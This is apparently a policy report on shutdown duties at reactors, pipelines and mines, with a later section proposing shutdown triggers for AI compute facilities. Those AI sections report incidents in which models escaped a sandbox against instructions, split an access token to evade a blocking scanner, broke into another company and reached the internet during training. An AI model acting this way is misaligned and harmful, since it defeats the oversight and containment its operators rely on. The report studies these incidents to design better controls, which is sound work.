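The call could therefore come 77 hours after the failed test. The operator does not have to report anything on Monday because the rule exempts the failure of a single component if its backup works. If the second generator also failed, the plant would have lost its emergency power, and the operator would have to call within eight hours even if the shutdown had not begun.

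The duty to call begins only when the operator starts to shut down. An operator that obeys its license must therefore call within hours. If it keeps running past the deadline instead, it has up to 60 days to report the breach in writing, unless something else on the list of events that require a call applies, because a missed deadline is not on that list. A drafter could close this gap by requiring a call whenever a completion time runs out, whether or not the operator then shuts down.

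The written report is more useful for checking whether the operator met the deadlines. It must give dates and approximate times, the cause of each failure if known, how the operator discovered it, how long a failed safety train stayed out of service after discovery, and any earlier similar events at the plant that the operator knows of.

Operators must report some breaches that nobody knew about at the time. Suppose a worker reconnects a generator's wiring wrongly on March 2, the test on March 31 reveals the mistake, and the crew corrects it within an hour. The operator has met the completion time, which began on discovery. But firm evidence shows that the generator was out of service for about four weeks, far longer than the license allows. NRC guidance treats that as prohibited operation, which the operator must report.

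The rule leaves out breaches of purely administrative requirements and late tests that the equipment then passed. It also leaves out breaches discovered after the NRC had relaxed the specification to permit the conduct. This last exception saves paperwork but keeps some old breaches off the record.

### The reporting rules in late 2026

Both rules were in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR. Its amendment history shows no change to the telephone rule since 2023 or to the written-report rule since 2007. Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework, requires the same four-hour call and written report in nearly the same words.

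The telephone rule is the more likely of the two to be narrowed. The NRC introduced it in 1980, requiring operators to report 12 kinds of event within an hour. Later amendments cut some categories and allowed more time for others. In 2018 a petitioner asked the agency to stop requiring nonemergency calls altogether, including the call for a required shutdown. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* evaluated a more limited draft that would remove six reporting requirements and keep those important to plant safety.

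In that analysis, the industry would save only about $4 million in operating costs, before discounting, over the whole period studied, roughly four days' revenue for one large reactor. The NRC would save about $5 million. Cost is therefore a weak reason to omit a telephone call requirement from a new license, although the NRC also argued that some of the reports were unimportant to safety or duplicated other sources.

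A broader proposal from September 2026 would update the requirements for nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule, so the existing duties should formally remain in force at the end of 2026. They may already be weaker in practice, because in February the NRC granted blanket enforcement discretion for some nonemergency reports.

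### Resident inspectors

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at reactor sites since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They read the control-room log, watch tests, walk through the plant and review the operator's judgments about damaged equipment. Section 50.70 of the NRC's rules entitles them to the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

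An inspector can catch errors that don't appear in a report. If the log lists a pump as working, the inspector can look at the pump, ask the mechanic or come back for the next test. But two inspectors can't watch a whole plant around the clock, so they check only a sample of its operations.

Those samples are likely to get smaller. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the inspection changes that the NRC approved in 2026 as the most substantial since the current oversight program began in 2000, with about 38 percent less safety inspection. That figure covers more than the resident inspectors, so the cut to their time could be larger or smaller. Operators will still have to report the faults they admit to, so the cut matters more for faults they have missed or have decided do not count.

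### Counting shutdowns and breaches

The form for the written report identifies the paragraph that required the report, so in principle anyone can count the completed shutdowns and the cases of prohibited operation. A completed shutdown shows that the duty worked, whereas prohibited operation shows that the plant ran in a condition its license did not allow, sometimes without anyone knowing. The telephone record can show more required shutdowns than the written reports do, because a crew that starts to reduce power but finishes the repair before reaching Mode 3 makes the telephone call without completing the shutdown.

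The share of breaches that operators report themselves is harder to work out. The operator writes all of these reports, even when an NRC inspector found the problem, so a researcher would have to read how each fault came to light to separate the operator's discoveries from the agency's. Even then, the total would leave out breaches that nobody found. The self-reported share would also rise if the NRC inspected less and found fewer problems, even if operators were no more candid.

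Enforcement totals don't give a rate of missed shutdown deadlines at reactors either. Morgan Lewis counts 73 escalated (more serious) NRC enforcement actions in 2024 and 71 in 2025. These totals include actions against individuals and companies without a license, and the NRC also licenses hospitals and industrial users of radioactive material.

### Hazardous-waste incinerators

US rules for hazardous-waste incinerators rely less on the operator's judgment. The operator must show in a performance test that the incinerator burns hot enough, and for long enough, to destroy toxic compounds. The test conditions then become limits on variables such as temperature and feed rate. Section 63.1206(c)(3) of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a system that immediately and automatically cuts off the waste feed when a monitored variable goes outside its limit.

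The cutoff is an automatic trip, but the rule also places a self-executing duty on the operator. If the system fails to stop the feed, the operator has broken the rule and must stop the feed by other means as quickly as possible. The feed must also stop if a required monitor malfunctions or any part of the cutoff system fails, much as a coal-mining machine must stop when its methane monitor is faulty.

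Waste already in the chamber keeps burning after the feed stops, so the operator must keep sending the gases through the pollution controls and keep monitoring them. The operator may take up to a minute to reduce the feed of pumpable waste, but not if the trigger was a problem such as a low chamber temperature. The operator can restart the feed without official permission once the readings are back within their limits.

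The operator must test the cutoff and its alarms every week. It can test less often, but at least monthly, if it documents that weekly tests would unduly disrupt the plant and that less frequent tests would be adequate. The tests help show whether a cutoff that has not operated for months is broken or has not been needed because the plant is well run.

The rule also requires the operator to investigate any exceedance that follows a cutoff and record what it did to prevent another. For every ten exceedances within a 60-day block while waste remains in the chamber, the operator must send the regulator a written report within five days of the tenth. This lets the regulator spot recurring problems without having to decide whether any one exceedance was dangerous. A single exceedance may come from an unusual drum of waste, but ten in 60 days suggest that the plant is running too close to its limits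 or that its repairs aren't working.

The NRC has long used a similar measure for reactors. It counts unplanned rapid shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and a rate above three has normally led to extra inspection.

Such counts are easy to misread. The incinerator rule counts exceedances, so a cautious operator that sets its cutoff to trigger slightly below the legal limit may have many cutoffs and nothing to report. A low count may also mean the monitor reads too low. The regulator therefore needs the calibration and test records along with the count.

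### If the operator lies

The reactor and incinerator rules both require an instrument that records a physical variable, reports from the operator, and access for someone who can inspect the equipment. The reporting duty is the easiest of the three for a dishonest operator to evade. If a crew writes "passed" after a generator fails its test, the record will not show that the completion time has started, and no telephone call or written report will follow.

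Instrument readings are harder to fake than log entries, because a real test burns fuel, heats the generator, adds to its running hours and produces a voltage. A false log entry would not match the records of those effects unless somebody altered them too. An inspector who watched the test, or who asks for another, doesn't have to rely on the log.

Outsiders can check whether the reactor has stopped more easily than whether it should have. A large reactor sends its power through meters that the grid operator also reads, so its owner could hardly claim to have shut it down while still selling electricity. But whether it should have stopped can depend on whether a standby generator works, which is hard to see from outside because the generator usually sits idle either way. An AI compute facility may be harder to check on both points, since it can stop one workload and use the same power for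 another.

The main deterrent to falsifying records is individual liability. A company might risk a fine to keep a reactor running, but the technician who signs the log has much less to gain and could go to prison. NRC rules require the information operators submit, and the records they must keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Section 50.5 forbids deliberate misconduct, and the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* states that the NRC can act against suppliers and contractors individually under that section. Willful violations can be crimes under section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act, and a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison.

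Prosecutors can act only after someone discovers the lie. The technician's colleagues may know about it before any inspector does, so federal law also protects nuclear workers from retaliation when they report safety violations.

At an incinerator, the monitor's reading triggers the waste cutoff, so an operator cannot prevent it by filing a false report. But the record uses the same reading, so an operator that tampers with the monitor can disable the cutoff and falsify the record at the same time. An inspector can still find the discrepancy by comparing the monitor's reading with one from a separate instrument.

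## Three shutdown duties that failed

A facility can keep running after it should have shut down because nobody measures the condition that triggers a shutdown, because staff explain it away, or because the operator hides it. Official investigators have documented a serious case of each. The duty to shut down came from the license at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, from federal regulations at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, and only from a company rule at Enbridge's oil pipeline in Michigan.

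### Davis-Besse: a leak nobody measured

The technical specifications for Davis-Besse barred any leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water under pressure. If the operator, FirstEnergy, found such a leak, it had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours. FirstEnergy had to trace and correct leakage of unknown origin only if it exceeded one gallon a minute. The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

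The leak was in the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and hold the mechanisms that move the control rods. Three nozzles cracked, and cooling water containing boric acid seeped out and corroded the steel. The NRC had known for decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, but its staff evidently assumed that water escaping from a hot reactor would flash to steam and leave harmless dry crystals.

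FirstEnergy tracked unexplained leakage by estimating how much water had gone missing and subtracting the losses it could account for.

| Period or limit | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | About 0.06 or less |
| Mid-1998 to mid-1999 | Up to 0.8 |
| After a repair in mid-1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Limit in the specifications | 1 |
| Later estimate for the nozzle at the worst corrosion | 0.025 |

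Most of the 1998 increase came from a faulty relief valve. FirstEnergy repaired it, but leakage stayed at least two and a half times as high as before the increase. The NRC did not press the company about the difference, because the total was still far below the one-gallon limit. The nozzle that did the worst damage was leaking at about a fortieth of that limit. The plant's daily leakage estimates were so rough that they sometimes came out negative, so they could not reveal this leak, even though the license banned it.

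There were other signs. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 it cleared boric acid from them 28 times and came to treat the cleaning as routine maintenance. Acid also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters picked up rust. In 1999, NRC inspectors called this a "distraction to plant personnel".

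A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refueling shutdown he showed an NRC resident inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs and said he would not have thought them significant. FirstEnergy recorded that workers had cleaned the lid before restart, but they had left some of the acid because too little time was scheduled to remove it all.

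None of this started the 36 hours, which began only when someone found a leak in the boundary. To find one, workers had to examine the nozzles with the reactor shut down. The NRC's rules did not require them to remove the insulation that hid some nozzles, although France required this at every refueling. For over a decade, mainly because of cost, FirstEnergy had also put off a modification that would have given its workers a better view. Without it, they had to look through openings of five by seven inches.

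#### The order the NRC did not issue

In spring 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can break off a nozzle and let the coolant escape. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling, at the end of March 2002.

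The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the agency believed it needed direct proof before it could order a shutdown for a breach of the specifications. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the agency could get that proof only with the reactor shut down.

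NRC staff then drafted an order, *Order Modifying License*, on the broader ground that a hazardous condition might exist. It would have taken effect immediately. According to a notice from NRC staff, FirstEnergy would have had to shut the reactor down by December 31 and then show "reasonable assurance" that the nozzles had no significant defects. This would have solved the problem of proof by putting the burden on the operator.

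At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials called the measures "window dressing". The staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk significantly, but the NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

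The NRC also relied, to a disputed extent, on a risk calculation. It put the chance of a nozzle accident at 1 in 50 a year and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370, for a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. For the seven extra weeks, it calculated a risk of about 1 in 200,000, though seven weeks' share of the yearly figure is closer to 1 in 140,000. Both seven-week figures are at least ten times what NRC guidance treated as acceptable for relaxing the specifications, and the calculation left out corrosion. NRC officials later denied having used the 1 in 200,000 figure, though it appears in the agency's written assessment.

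The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the commission that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not settle the question because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC (2004) also objected that GAO's draft was not balanced.

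In March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the coolant, and it had bulged and begun to crack. No radiation escaped. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid would have failed after another 2 to 13 months of operation. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement power.

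The disputed delay lasted seven weeks, so FirstEnergy would have found the cavity only a little sooner if the NRC had issued the order. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, and a proper inspection of the lid during the 2000 refueling might have revealed it almost two years earlier.

Afterward, the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognize the signs of boric acid corrosion. FirstEnergy replaced the plant's reactor lid and its managers. GAO also recommended specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, but the NRC said its existing guidance was sufficient. In the previous 28 years, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down. It issued that order to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after discovering control-room staff asleep on duty.

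A regulator that so rarely issues shutdown orders offers little protection when nobody measures the condition that should trigger a shutdown. If no instrument can detect the condition, the license should set a deadline for a physical inspection and require a shutdown if the operator misses it. The NRC would then have to prove only that the deadline passed without an inspection.

### Marshall: a leak with a harmless explanation

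Enbridge runs Line 6B, which carries crude oil across Michigan, from a control center in Edmonton, Alberta. A company rule required staff to shut down a line if they saw abnormal pressure or flow for which "a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period". Enbridge adopted the rule after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when staff kept pumping oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. They had blamed the alarms on faulty instruments and on column separation, a pocket of vapor that forms where the pressure in a pipeline is too low. Operators normally remove the pocket by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil.

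In July 2010, Enbridge staff made the same mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives the sequence of events in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The times are Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, July 25, 5:58 p.m. | Line 6B ruptures near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown |
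| By 6:03 p.m. | A leak alarm sounds. An analyst blames column separation, and the alarm clears as the oil stops flowing |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell to 911, but firefighters can't find the source |
| Monday, 4:04 a.m. | Staff restart the line and pump for about an hour |
| 7:20 a.m. | Staff restart it again and pump for about half an hour |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager sees no need to send someone to walk along the line |
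| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker telephones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Staff close valves on both sides of the rupture |

About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped into wetlands, a creek and the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and nobody died. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. The underlying cause was cracks in corroded pipe, which an inspection tool had detected in 2005 and Enbridge had not repaired. But 81 percent of the oil escaped because of the two restarts.

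#### How staff got past ten minutes

During the first restart, the operator told his shift lead that after ten minutes there was still almost no pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station, just upstream of the break. A shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping. Another shift lead used a draft procedure that Enbridge had not approved. It allowed time to refill the line before the ten minutes began. He estimated that refilling would take about 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for an hour.

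The procedures in force did not allow this. The ten-minute limit applied to column separation too, so staff had to shut the line down if they had not restored the column by then. Column separation was also a poor explanation, because the land around Marshall is fairly flat and column separation is most common where a pipeline climbs. A rupture can produce the same indication, since the oil that drains out leaves a void in the pipe. The leak-detection software becomes unreliable when there is vapor in the line, so the analyst relied on the diagnosis of column separation to tell the shift lead that the leak alarm was "false".

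A simpler check, however, suggested a leak. Staff were pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but after nearly an hour the terminal at the far end had received only about 71,000. One of Enbridge's procedures required staff to treat a leak as confirmed if the difference exceeded 10 percent. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking", and after the second attempt he said that something felt wrong. The control center's operators had the authority to stop a line without fear of punishment.

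The NTSB attributes much of this to poor teamwork. The on-call supervisor deferred to the analyst, who was not in charge, and none of the decision-makers looked for another explanation. Experience also misled them. The analyst said that three of his five calls on a typical shift were about column separation, and few of the staff had ever dealt with a rupture. Column separation was therefore a reasonable first guess, but Line 6B had produced only three column-separation alarms in the previous year, none near Marshall.

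Stopping each restart after ten minutes would have cut the pumping from about 90 minutes to 20, and preventing the restarts would have avoided all of it. The line was already shut down on Sunday evening, with valves closed on both sides of the rupture. Enbridge's procedure called for a field check after a suspected column separation, and then a supervisor's permission to restart. The supervisor approved the second restart by telephone before anyone had done the field check. A supervisor had also approved a third restart just before the utility worker called.

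#### The remedy

The NTSB issued 19 new recommendations. Six went to Enbridge, including one to train control-center staff together twice a year to recognize emergencies. The board also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require team training and to extend its qualification rules to everyone involved in operating decisions. The regulator published lessons from the spill in 2014 (Chemical Facility Security News, 2014).

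Training should help staff find the right explanation more often. But if staff had followed the existing limit, it would have stopped each restart after ten minutes even when their explanation was wrong. A license should forbid anyone on shift from extending the time limit or replacing it with an unapproved procedure, and only normal readings or a site inspection should end the limit. A restart after an unexplained stop should always require the inspection.

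The drawback is that operators would sometimes shut down for a harmless vapor pocket. In 2010, Enbridge's control center called on an analyst about leak alarms between 1.6 and 4.2 times per shift across its network. A drafter would have to allow for the brief disturbances of a normal startup by setting a fixed period, rather than letting the shift lead estimate one at the time.

### Upper Big Branch: two sets of books

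The methane limits for US coal mines depend on people who test the air and record the results. At Upper Big Branch, a mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy, the company hid hazards from the officials who were supposed to check for them.

*Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) report by Page, Watkins and colleagues, is based on interviews with 269 people and about 88,000 pages of documents. At about 3:02 p.m. on April 5, 2010, methane ignited at the longwall shearer, a machine with rotating drums that cut coal. The burning gas caused a small explosion, which set off a much larger one in the coal dust that had built up in the mine. Twenty-nine miners died and two were injured in the worst US coal mine disaster in 40 years.

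The shearer was missing some of its water sprays, and its cutting bits were worn. Worn bits can heat the rock enough to ignite gas. Crews had also spread too little rock dust to keep the coal dust from exploding. Page and colleagues concluded that basic safety measures against any one of the three events (the ignition, the methane explosion or the dust explosion) would have saved everyone.

#### How the company hid the hazards

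Mine examiners must record the hazards they find in a book that miners and inspectors can read. Massey recorded some hazards only in a second set of books, which covered production and maintenance. When inspectors arrived, staff warned the crews underground, who could then conceal violations. A federal court convicted the subsidiary's head of security of lying to MSHA about these warnings.

Page and colleagues describe four ways the examinations failed. Examiners skipped some examinations, overlooked obvious hazards in others, did not record all the hazards they found, and left recorded hazards uncorrected. Any of these failures could keep the duty to stop from working, and an inspector who read only the official book could not detect a hazard missing from it.

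MSHA received no safety complaints from miners at Upper Big Branch in roughly the four years before the explosion, although the mine had an extensive record of violations. Witnesses said managers had told miners that raising concerns would put their jobs at risk. An agency that measured danger by counting complaints would have rated the mine as safe. The lack of complaints at a mine with so many violations was a warning sign, and it should have prompted investigators to interview miners away from the site.

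#### Did disabled methane monitors cause the explosion?

Page and colleagues attribute the Upper Big Branch explosion to a buildup of methane, its ignition at the shearer, and coal dust. They do not list a disabled methane monitor among the physical causes, so it would be wrong to cite the explosion as a case of disabled monitors, as is sometimes done. A methane monitor should switch off the machine it is mounted on before the gas can explode, and MSHA's investigators did examine these monitors. But even a working monitor measures only the air at its sensor, and Page and colleagues think the gas probably moved to the shearer from behind the steel shields that hold up the roof.

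In January 2011 Massey's general counsel instead blamed a sudden, massive inflow of natural gas and denied that worn bits, the water sprays or coal dust had played a meaningful part, according to NPR's *Feds Illustrate Likely Cause of Upper Big Branch Mine Blast* (2011). If he was right, a methane limit might have given the crew very little time to act. MSHA considered and rejected the possibilities that the miners had cut into a gas well or that an earth tremor had released gas. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report of a separate panel appointed by West Virginia's governor, also blamed a failure of basic safety practices.

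The later remedy was mostly penalties. Alpha, which had taken over Massey's operations, agreed to a $209.5 million settlement, including $10.8 million in civil penalties for Upper Big Branch, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Upper Big Branch Mine Disaster*. Penalties on this scale may deter other companies, but they come only after someone has exposed the concealment.

A license could make concealment harder by treating a hazard as discovered once any employee records it in any company document, including a maintenance log, so that a second set of books would prove the breach. The license should also forbid staff to warn one another of an inspection, as the NRC does at reactors, and require instrument readings to go to the regulator automatically.

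### Failure types and drafting remedies

These three cases were chosen because the duty failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such duties work. That would require counts of required shutdowns and missed deadlines. The remedies below are also inferences from single accidents, and none of the investigations tested them.

| Failure | Where it happened | Warning sign | Drafting remedy |
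|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures the trigger | Davis-Besse | Repeated cleaning, clogged filters and leakage that stayed above its old level | Set a date for a physical inspection, and require a shutdown if the operator misses it |
| The regulator thinks it needs proof that only a shutdown can provide | Davis-Besse | The same fault at similar plants | Make the operator show that its plant is free of the fault by a fixed date |
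| Staff explain the trigger away | Marshall | Far more oil going in than coming out | Forbid staff to extend the time limit, and let only normal readings or a site inspection end it |
| Staff restart without finding the cause | Marshall | A second failed attempt to raise the pressure | Require an inspection before any restart |
| The operator hides the trigger | Upper Big Branch | No complaints at a mine with many violations | Count a hazard as discovered once any company record mentions it, and send readings directly to the regulator |

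## Choosing triggers for an AI compute facility

The license at Davis-Besse banned a leak that nobody could measure, and a license for an AI compute facility could easily repeat the mistake by requiring the operator to stop any "dangerous" model. The conditions an operator might be able to measure fall into four kinds. The wording and numbers below are illustrative.

| Kind of trigger | Example wording |
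|---|---|
| Lost safeguard | The operator must stop a workload if the monitoring system has not examined the model's actions for 30 minutes, if the workload can reach a network address the license does not list, or if the operator has missed a scheduled security test |
| Harmful event | The operator must stop the workloads involved if a model enters an outside computer system the license does not list, or if anyone copies model weights out of the facility without written approval |
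| Capability threshold | The operator must stop training a model that scores above a stated level on a named test, unless the safeguards the license requires at that level are working |
| Computing total | The operator must stop a training run at 10²⁶ operations and may continue only after completing the named tests |

A good trigger for an AI compute facility, as for a reactor, mine or well, is measurable by the operator, occurs early enough for a shutdown to help, and is hard to dispute.

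### Lost safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls OpenAI adopted afterward, two of which could go into a license almost unchanged. The first requires an automated system to monitor all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior) and all testing in which a capable model uses tools. The second requires that a break-in to one workload or service not open a route to the internet by itself. This requirement is close to the single-failure criterion for reactors.

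Gaps in monitoring show up in the system's own logs. Isolation is harder to measure, because a network with an undiscovered hole looks the same as one without. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A license could treat a successful breakout as a failed surveillance test, like a generator that doesn't start, so the operator would have to act before any harm occurred.

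Disputes would mostly concern partial failures. For example, the license has to specify beforehand whether a monitor that examines 95 percent of a model's actions counts as working.

OpenAI seems open to rules of this kind. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, and the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. It does not propose a shutdown for those that fail to do so.

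### Harmful events

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two incidents at the company that show how much a trigger's wording matters. Both involved an internal model built to work alone for long periods.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results on a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them to GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub. If a license banned access "without authorization", an operator could argue that the benchmark's instructions had authorized the post. The operator could not make that argument if the license instead listed the permitted addresses.

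In the other, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that scored its work. When a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. A trigger that covers only outside systems could miss this behavior, which is at least as clear a sign that the controls were failing.

A harmful event comes later than the loss of a safeguard, but shutting down the facility can still limit the damage from a break-in. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet and OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

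Shutting down the facility doesn't retrieve weights that have already been stolen, so the theft trigger in the table would help only if the copying were still under way or the thief still had access. A limit on how much data may leave the facility would take effect sooner.

OpenAI now has an automatic trip for one such event. Its training work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A license could also require the operator to stop the work by other means if the trip fails, as the incinerator rule does.

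### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory regulation based on capabilities.

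Few companies define such levels in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most use vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's fairly precise threshold for AI that improves itself is an exception. A model reaches it if it helps produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". But an operator that waited several months to confirm the result would stop very late.

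Tests also leave room for dispute about when a model has reached the threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, but it did not name Astra a Critical model until September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A duty that applied once a model "has reached" the Critical level would have started 25 days later than one that applied when the operator could no longer rule that out. The second wording is better because, like the NRC's draft order for Davis-Besse, it makes the operator show that the danger is absent.

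In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site InfoCom that cites TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two problems with the measure. Perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator could hardly enforce a limit based on such values.

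A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the model recognized a test, a license could treat that test as not performed.

### Computing totals

Total computation is the easiest trigger to measure. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so the operator would know the stopping date weeks ahead. Disputes could still arise over whether two linked runs count as one.

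A model's total training compute is a poor measure of what it can do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". The developer then owes extra duties but doesn't have to stop. Later improvements, such as better tools, can make a model more capable without a comparable amount of new training.

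The total is more useful for setting when other tests are due. Stelling and colleagues found that, of twelve companies, only Anthropic tied the frequency of its capability tests to both elapsed time and computing, and seven made almost no commitment to regular tests. A license that stopped every run at a stated total until the operator had tested the model would work like a surveillance requirement.

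The loss of a safeguard should therefore be the main shutdown trigger, with harmful events as a second trigger to cover failures nobody listed. Capability test results would normally determine which safeguards the facility needs, and would require the operator to stop only if those safeguards weren't in place.

### What the companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two more reviewed them. A score of 50 percent means a company has addressed a criterion moderately, with important gaps.

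One criterion was whether the company has a clear policy to pause development when it cannot achieve the required safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less.

| Company | Commitment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
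| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a model as a last resort | Weaker for models in use: "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| Meta | To stop development if its safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Optional, and only for risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

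Stelling and colleagues say they mark down discretionary language, yet they gave xAI's "may" the same score as OpenAI's "halt", which seems inconsistent. They scored only what the companies published, so the scores don't show whether a company would follow its own policy.

A company can also withdraw a threshold it set for itself. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

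Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026, when it replaced its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reason was competition, as the headline indicates. The older policy had already stated that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed similar abilities without them.

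Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone pause, but each loses ground by pausing alone. A license condition would at least bind every competitor whose facilities needed the license.

California has made the promises partly binding. Its law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

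OpenAI has an internal rule that looks more like a self-executing duty. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity", according to OpenAI's August post. Enbridge had a similar ten-minute rule, and its staff got around it by settling on a harmless explanation.

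### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, without a public order to do so.

| Company and time | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July 20 | The long-running model evaded its sandbox and a scanner | Employees' use of that model | OpenAI gives no length |
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned training run; research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Two weeks for the models meant for release; until August 28 for the largest run; case by case for the rest |
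| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic announced it a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, by the end of November | A decision the company says it made independently of any incidents | The start of training for new advanced models | Six weeks |

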